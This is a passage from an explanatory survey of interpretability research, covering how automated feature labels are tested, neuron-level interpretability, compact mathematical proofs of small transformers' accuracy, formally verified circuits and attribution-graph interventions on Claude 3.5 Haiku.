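A wrong label can score high on these tests if it is correlated with the true one. Suppose a feature is active exactly when someone is about to point out a security flaw, but its label is "code with a security flaw". Out of 10,000 test passages, 100 contain flawed code, 100 contain someone about to point out a flaw, and 98 contain both. A perfect simulator that uses the wrong label will reach a correlation of about 0.98. If the two always occurred together in the test passages, it would reach 1. A more accurate simulator would not help, because the two labels give the same predictions on almost every passage. Separating them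 requires new passages, such as flawed code that nobody comments on, and someone has to think of the rival label before writing them.

These labels also usually describe only what activates a feature, so a label can be completely right about the inputs and still omit the feature's effect on the output.

### Good scores on random networks

The weight-randomisation test for saliency maps has a counterpart for labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Some copies kept the trained vectors that represent the input tokens, while others were fully randomised. As a control, they fed the trained models a fresh random vector for each token, so that no word had a consistent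 representation. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and judged the labels by fuzzing.

For the largest model in the study, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. But the random copies of the smallest model scored worse than the original, so the test was less informative for larger models.

Many of the labels for random networks are probably true. A random network still turns the word "Monday" into a characteristic activation, and an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active only on "Monday". The label "the word Monday" would then be accurate and score highly, although the network has learned nothing about days. To look for such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as one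 would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Most features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. An average score doesn't show this difference, which matters because questions about deception or intent depend on the abstract labels.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Templeton and colleagues compared seven of their features with difference-of-means vectors computed from only one or two examples of each kind. These vectors steered about as well as the features in two cases and failed in the other five. The researchers warned that more examples might change the result, and later comparisons suggest that they do.

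AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares how well different methods detect 500 concepts, taken from the automatic labels of public sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Language models wrote text with and without each concept. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher value to a random passage with the concept than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Differences of means scored 0.94, but the autoencoder feature labeled with the concept scored only 0.70. When the researchers instead picked the feature that best fitted the training examples, the score rose above 0.9. The autoencoders therefore often contained a good direction for a concept, but the label was on a different feature.

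Better selection did not help with steering. A judge model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 and gave high ratings only to fluent answers that expressed the concept and followed the user's instructions. Autoencoder features averaged about 0.17 and differences of means 0.24. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.89.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on those new kinds. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

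These comparisons don't show that the features are meaningless. If researchers already know which concept they want and have labelled examples of it, a probe is the obvious choice. Sparse autoencoders can still find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet would take more computation than training the model did. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the Anthropic team's shift away from fully decomposing models into components and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

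### The case for individual neurons

Researchers could avoid learned dictionaries if they could interpret the network's own neurons. Each neuron in a language model's layers computes a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The neuron is therefore a built-in steering vector whose strength depends on the text.

Most of the field had given up on neurons as units of explanation because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The common explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

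In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, audited samples of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative values as two separate poles. About 90 percent of poles had one main function, another 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 project had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

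The new figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence of letters. This looks like one job that grew if you know the history, but someone who saw only the final responses might count two. The figure also depends on how strong a response must be to count, since a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the estimate preliminary and warns against relying on the exact number.

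*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. When neurons were judged by what they add, they contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

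The two estimates measure different things, since a neuron with two unrelated functions may never perform both at once. But both indicate that neurons are less mixed in function than their inputs alone suggested.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides may be partly right. On this view, networks compress many concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in their neurons, where overlap would cause too much interference. Probes or dictionaries would then still be needed for the residual stream, even if neurons were readable.

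### Checking a neuron's label

Neurons do make some claims easier to verify. A direction from a sparse autoencoder is an estimate learned by a second network, whose reconstruction leaves out part of the activation. A neuron is part of the original model, so anyone with the weights can read off the exact vector it adds, and can switch it off without reconstruction error affecting the result.

The weights give that vector exactly, but people still have to interpret it, and the words they use to describe it are an approximation. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector inside the network into words by averaging derivatives over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and their improved version also has to filter out spurious words.

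Labels based only on inputs also fail for neurons. The automatic description of the "John" neuron did not mention John. Cammarata reports a similar failure with the Titanic neuron, which seemed to respond to several unrelated things until it became clear that the next word in many of those cases was "boat". The labelling tool had used only the text before each response.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, put written labels through several tests on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

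- A judge model used the label to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy.
- The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong responses with values simulated from the label. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- A language model used the label to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

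A label can easily pass the comparison with random text. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the label "places in the American West" would also do well, because few random passages mention either. The replacement test is much stronger than an ordinary simulation score, because it measures whether the label captures what the rest of the model depends on from the neuron. The writing test uses text that the labeller didn't see, but a passage written to fit a label may also include correlated concepts, and the test doesn't reveal what else activates the neuron. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes. A label that left out the tornadoes could pass all three tests, because rare responses barely affect an average, even though they may be the important ones for a safety claim.

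Labels for neurons still have practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their labels, the passages that activate them most, and their contributions to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

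The number of labels to check is another obstacle. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92 percent of neuron values on each token in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same rise in error as the limit for 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high because the largest model has many more neurons. A full account of one prediction therefore takes far more labels in a large model, and an error in any of them could matter.

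Many claims also concern several neurons at once. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. Even with a correct label for every neuron, researchers would have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

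## Circuits with mathematical proofs

A circuit is a claim about how a network's components combine to produce a behaviour. Researchers usually test such claims on a sample of inputs, but for small networks they can sometimes prove them. They can use a circuit to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, or prove that the circuit's outputs stay close to the whole network's throughout a region of inputs.

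### Turning an explanation into a verifier

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had a single layer with one attention head, a component that assigns a weight to each input number and uses these weights to average the information about them. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

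To prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, researchers write a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E and returns the bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi denote it by V(θ, E). The bound has to be valid whatever E contains. Otherwise the verifier could return 100 percent just because E contained that figure. A false explanation can therefore make the bound lower than necessary, but it can't raise it above the true accuracy.

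The proof consists of a mathematical argument that V is valid for any weights, together with a record of running V on the network. The argument is short compared with the record, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that V performs. A proof is compact if it takes few operations to check. The time people spend studying the network does not count toward the length, as Gross explained in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025).

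A verifier that always returns 0 needs no explanation. Its bound is valid for every network but gives no information, so researchers call it vacuous. A brute-force verifier also needs no explanation, because it runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. This takes about a minute for four numbers, but there are 64 times as many inputs for each additional number, and about 10³⁶ inputs for twenty numbers. If the brute-force verifier stopped halfway, it would prove an accuracy of at most 50 percent. If E captures something real about the network, V should be able to prove a higher accuracy than that with the same amount of computation.

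### How the networks find the largest number

Gross and colleagues worked out the explanation by studying the model's weights. The weight the attention head gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. In the sequence (12, 59, 60, 5), 60 gets about 77 percent of the total weight and 59 gets nearly all the rest. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights, so 60 gets the highest score.

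Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters, since all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 percent of sequences. The order of the numbers has little effect. Removing its influence on the attention weights raised the average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. A direct path from the last number to the output also contributes very little.

### From 140 trillion operations to 2 million

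This explanation lets a verifier skip most inputs. Consider the sequence (12, 33, 60, 5). The 12 and the 33 contribute separately to the evidence for any wrong answer. If the network got this sequence wrong, it would still be wrong after someone replaced the less harmful of the two numbers with a copy of the more harmful one. So if the network is right about (12, 12, 60, 5) and (33, 33, 60, 5), it must be right about (12, 33, 60, 5) as well. (The order of the numbers has a small effect, which the verifier handles by assuming the worst order.)

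The verifier therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ (262,144) ways to choose them, and the verifier can reuse much of its arithmetic from one choice to the next. This "cubic" proof takes about 34 million operations instead of 140 trillion and proves an average accuracy of 95.3 percent.

To reduce the computation further, the verifier has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Because the head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest, the verifier can group those numbers together and assume that each causes as much error as the worst of them. This takes fewer operations, but the bound is looser because the worst case rarely occurs.

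| Proof strategy | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention weights | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic, both simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
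| Sub-cubic, cheapest check of attention weights | 2 million | 31.6% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest check of both | 2 million | 28.3% |

The averaging trick fixes a problem that arises when the verifier handles only two numbers at a time. Suppose we want the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Let f be 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. Let g be 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, plus or minus 1 depending on z. The sum is never below 9, but a verifier that minimises f and g separately will use y = 2 for f and y = 1 for g, and get −1. If it first moves the average of g over z for each y into f, the first part is 10 for either y and the remainder is at least −1, which gives the correct bound of 9. The trick works well when g barely depends on z, and the researchers knew from their explanation which parts of the network barely depend on which numbers.

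The simplifications in the lower rows loosened the bound without saving operations on networks this small. One reason is that every strategy still had to multiply out the matrices that copy numbers to the output. Gross and colleagues did not understand how those matrices copy the numbers, and could not find a way to bound the copying with less computation.

### Why understanding shortens a proof

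Brute force treats the network as a table with a score for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 64⁴ inputs, about a billion entries in all. An explanation replaces many of these entries with a rule. Gross and colleagues counted the numbers each proof strategy left free, assuming the structure in its explanation was right. The cubic proof left about 16,000, and the shorter proofs left between 4,000 and 8,000. The verifier has to check whatever the explanation leaves free, so it has less to check when the explanation is better.

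The bound also depends on how closely the network follows the explanation. Some strategies replace the table of attention scores with a simple approximation in which the scores depend almost entirely on the size of each number. For a given strategy, the proven accuracy tended to be higher for those of the 151 networks that the approximation fitted better. But even for the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation in the bounds.

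The proof does not test the words in the explanation. The verifier uses the simplified table of scores, so it would return the same bound if the researchers had said that the head responds to price instead of size. A proven accuracy of 95 percent also allows any behaviour on the other 5 percent of inputs, which may be the ones that matter for safety. Gross told Filan that the same strategy could prove that no input triggers a given behaviour, but that the bounds might be much worse.

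### How small errors compound

A proof must cover the worst case for everything that the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and their sum will typically be about 0.3. Without any information about the signs, the proof must allow for a sum of 10, about 30 times as much. If it overestimates by the same factor at each of three successive steps, its final error bound will be roughly 30,000 times too large.

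Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. The error was small when they approximated the finished product. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

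Some of the ignored terms do nothing anywhere in the network, so researchers might be able to train them away. Others are useful to a different circuit and have to stay. Gross gave Filan the example of random vectors in a high-dimensional space, which are almost always nearly perpendicular and so barely interfere with each other. There is no known quick way to prove this, so a verifier would have to compare every pair, which for a million vectors means about 500 billion comparisons. Gross thinks researchers may have to rearrange the network so that its vectors follow a pattern that makes interference easy to bound.

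Researchers disagree about whether such problems can be overcome. Gross said in 2025 that he had found no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original work, considers provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for heuristic estimates of what typically happens instead of worst-case proofs.

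### Proofs for other small networks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to examine two conflicting mechanisms that earlier researchers had proposed for the same model. Their networks receive two rearrangements of five objects and output the rearrangement produced by combining them. The 120 possible rearrangements give 14,400 input pairs. One of the earlier accounts relied on the fact that each neuron responds in almost the same way to whole families of rearrangements. Wu and colleagues turned this account into a verifier, which returned a bound of 0 percent for all 100 networks they trained.

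In their own account, each neuron's weights also correspond to a pair of points from a small symmetrical set, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and every rearrangement shuffles these points among themselves. If a network worked exactly like this, its score for an answer would depend only on how that answer relates to the correct one, so checking one input pair would be enough to check all 14,400. The verifier builds this idealised network and runs it once to find how far the correct answer's score is above the others. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. For every input pair where the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

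This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and it proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks. It proved nothing for about half of them. These failures exposed a gap in Wu and colleagues' understanding. When they inspected the networks, they found that many did not fit the explanation, for example because neurons were missing for some pairs of points.

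Interventions had not settled the dispute. The account based on families of rearrangements had first been tested by intervening on a network. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the account could not be true and got similar results. But a vacuous bound is weak evidence against an explanation, since the verifier may rely on assumptions that are more pessimistic than necessary.

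The networks that find the largest number contain only an attention head. Most transformers also have layers of neurons, whose outputs are harder to summarise because a neuron passes on positive values and blocks negative ones. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network that adds two numbers a and b and outputs the remainder after division by 59. They found that its 512 neurons approximate integrals of the form

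∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses, c is a candidate answer, and ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve.

The account leads to a short proof because the slope of the curve is never more than 2. The verifier can therefore bound the error of each rectangle from its width and position, which can be read off the weights. The same calculation covers every a, b and c. The proven error bounds for the four main frequencies were between 48 and 70 percent of the size of the integral, whereas the true errors were 3 to 5 percent. The proof rules out that the neurons do something entirely different, but its bounds are more than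 ten times larger than the true errors.

The account was also incomplete, even though its bound was valid. Yip and colleagues derived a formula for the network's scores, but it fitted them less well than a simpler formula that earlier researchers had found for a different algorithm. The discrepancy came from a weaker second frequency in most neurons, which helps the network on inputs where the main frequency gives every answer nearly the same score.

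### Attempts to scale the proofs up

People wrote all of these proofs by hand for one task at a time. A more recent approach starts from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to turn any crosscoder into a proof. At layer l, the gap εₗ between the real activation and the rebuilt one satisfies

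εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + τₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs and τₗ is the new error that arises at that layer. If K is 3 at each of four layers, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to 0.81 even if no layer adds any error of its own.

The new error arises partly because a proof that takes little compute has to consider features one at a time, while a neuron responds to their sum. If one feature contributes −2 to a neuron and another contributes 3, the neuron outputs 1. Applying the neuron to each feature separately and adding the results gives 0 + 3 = 3. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, this raised the dominant feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. They could still prove useful results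 only about individual layers of neurons, not about the whole model.

Changing the network may be easier than changing the proof. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that train networks further to suppress the small terms that cause errors to compound. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed a paper on this idea, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation* by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, as forthcoming. A proof obtained this way would apply to the altered network, not the original.

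### Circuits that provably match a network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) aim to prove that a circuit produces nearly the same outputs as the whole network. To run a circuit by itself, researchers have to replace the activations of all the other components, commonly with zero or each component's average activation. This step is called patching. Researchers then compare the circuit with the network on a sample of inputs, but a circuit that passes on the whole sample may still fail on a slightly different input.

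Hadad and colleagues define two properties that rule this out within a stated region. Let f be the network and f_C(x | α) the output of circuit C on input x when the other components have values α. The region contains every input within distance ε of one of the given inputs, and δ is the largest difference in output that the researchers accept.

- Input robustness: for a fixed α, the distance between f_C(z | α) and f(z) is at most δ for every z in the region.
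- Patching robustness: for each given input x, the distance between f_C(x | α) and f(x) is at most δ for every α that the other components could produce on some input in the region.

Suppose a network computes f(x) = 3x + max(0, x − 1), and a circuit keeps the 3x but replaces the second term with 0. Their outputs are the same for x up to 1, but at x = 1.1 the network outputs 3.4 and the circuit 3.3. This is the largest difference between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, so the circuit is input-robust over that region if δ is 0.1 but not if δ is 0.05. The test for patching robustness at x = 1 keeps the input fixed and gives the second term every value it can have in the region, from 0 to 0.1. The circuit's output then varies between 3 and 3.1, which is within 0.1 of the network's output of 3, so the circuit is also patching-robust if δ is 0.1.

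Existing verifiers analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than δ. Analysing the halves together can give a tighter bound on this difference than comparing their separate output ranges. In the example, the network's output ranges from 2.7 to 3.4 and the circuit's from 2.7 to 3.3, so the ranges alone would allow a difference of 0.7. For patching robustness, the circuit receives x, the network receives any z in the region, and the removed components in the circuit's half take their values from the network's half.

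The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, much like the search for sufficient reasons among input features. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is still robust. The table compares this with a search that tests each removal on sampled inputs. Size is the average number of components in a circuit. The components are neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the other tasks.

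| Images | Sampled: time | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Proved: time | Proved: size | Proved: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 | 100% |

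The method guarantees the 100 percent, because the search rejects any circuit without a proof. The experiment shows how often sampling fails and how much a guarantee adds to circuit size and search time. On the photos, the proved circuits were about a sixth larger than the sampled ones and took nearly 50 minutes each to find. The results for patching were similar. When the researchers patched with zeros, 46 percent of the photo circuits and 58 percent of the digit circuits were robust. The proved circuits were no larger on average for the digits, and only slightly larger for the photos.

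Each proof guarantees that the circuit's scores stay within δ of the network's scores near the given inputs. If the network's leading class is ahead by more than 2δ, the circuit must also choose that class. The circuit may behave quite differently farther from those inputs. As with provable attributions, the proof does not establish what any component means.

### What counts as a minimal circuit

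The whole network always matches itself, so a circuit is only informative if it leaves things out. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂,

where ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit combines only the components it contains, and here it has to match the network exactly.

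- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component that it cannot lose. The whole network already qualifies, because it fails without v₁, even though v₆ is always 0 and does nothing.
- A locally minimal circuit cannot lose any single component. An example is {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves v₁, which works.
- A subset-minimal circuit cannot lose any combination of components. An example is {v₂, v₄}, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither component is enough alone.
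- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest possible. Here this is {v₁}.

The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both subset-minimal, but they suggest different explanations of how the network works. In the first, the network reads x₂ directly, and in the second, it recovers x₂ from x₁ and a comparison. Both circuits match the network on every input, so proving that they agree with it does not show which explanation is correct.

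In this toy network, adding v₂ to the working circuit {v₁} breaks it. Because adding components can break a circuit, a search that removes them one at a time can stop too early. Starting from the whole network, the search can remove v₆, but removing any one of the other five then breaks the circuit, so it never reaches {v₁}. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a working circuit if circuits must be both input-robust and patching-robust and two further conditions hold. The patching region must contain the input region, and any mixture of activations that the components can produce separately must count as possible. The one-by-one search then always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

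### How hard it is to find a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how the computation needed to find circuits grows with network size. Hadad and colleagues credit them with the notion of quasi-minimality and a fast way to achieve it. The method lists the components in some order and removes the first half. If the circuit still works, it removes more, and if not, it puts some back. It keeps halving the uncertain part of the list until it finds a component whose removal breaks the circuit. For 1,000 components this takes about 10 checks, whereas trying each component once takes 1,000 and guaranteeing local minimality can take on the order of a million.

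Each check can itself be hard. For example, an empty circuit that always outputs 0 matches a network with binary inputs and outputs if and only if no input makes the network output 1. Since a network can represent any logical formula, a general method for checking circuits could also determine whether a formula can ever be true. No fast method can do this for all formulas if P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved assumption that some problems have no fast solution even though a proposed answer is easy to check.

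Checking a circuit on a single input is easy, but finding one can be hard. Suppose five neurons contribute 5, 8, 13, 20 and −21 to an output, for a total of 25. The neurons that contribute 5 and 20 form a smaller circuit with the same output. Finding such a combination among thousands of neurons is a version of the subset-sum problem, which has no fast general solution if P ≠ NP.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. The hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, was that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Both results above still stand, because P ≠ NP does not depend on the hypothesis. But P ≠ NP alone does not imply that finding or checking circuits takes exponential time.

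These are worst cases, but for particular networks researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues do this with blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. If {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets, every working circuit must contain a and either b or c, so it has at least two components. They searched for blocking sets of up to three components and calculated the size of the smallest circuit that could include a component from each. In some runs, the one-by-one search had already found a circuit of that size.

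## Circuits tested by intervention

Researchers have proved circuits only for small networks. For large language models, they test a proposed circuit by intervening on the model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

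### Building an attribution graph

To find out, the researchers worked with a replacement model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how they built one by replacing the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the neurons output instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the strengths of that layer's features are

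aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ),

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the neurons is

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ,

where the sum runs over every layer k up to l. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make the predictions accurate while keeping few features active. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

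By itself, such a replacement model often gives a different output from the original. The best one for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the neurons' real outputs. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token position takes from the others. These corrections guarantee exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

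With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features and error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ,

the strength of s multiplied by the weight of the connection. Suppose that a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes another 1.5, the total is 3.5, and the "Austin" feature is active if its threshold is lower than that.

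An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of contributions, so an algorithm removes the parts of the graph with little influence on the answer. The reduced graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, these activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use both the two-step path and the shortcut.

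### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the corrected replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They settled on their labels and groups first, then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made Haiku continue with something other than a capital.

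In the most specific test, they replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found the features for "California" in the new graph. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Šekrst and Geld call this the best available standard for testing an explanation, because the researchers took the features from the replacement model but measured the effect in the original. If the graph had misrepresented Haiku, the predicted answer would probably not have appeared. The answer also changed to one particular capital, which is much harder to attribute to general damage than the loss of "Austin" alone.

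The researchers could choose where and how strongly to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues write that they typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, mainly when the new features represented a place that was not a US state. The swap shows that the "Texas" features can control the answer, but because the shortcut also exists, it doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came through them.

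### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The error terms are one reason for the failures. They feed into later features, but nothing in the graph feeds into them and nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled letters, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

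Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because of a feature marking B as the correct option. The graph did not show how the model identified B as correct, because that step depended on attention. Anthropic later extended the graphs to cover some of these computations. The graphs also show only active features, but a model may give an answer because something switched a feature off.

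Ameisen and colleagues tested more broadly whether the graphs predicted the effects of interventions. They removed features from the original model one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

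Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person reading a graph can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Follow-up interventions can take longer.

### Interchange interventions

The California swap is close to a standard test called an interchange intervention. Researchers run a network on one input, the base, but replace part of its internal state with the same part from its run on another input, the source. They do the same to an algorithm they think the network implements, and check whether the two outputs match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs match.

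*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of symbols, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

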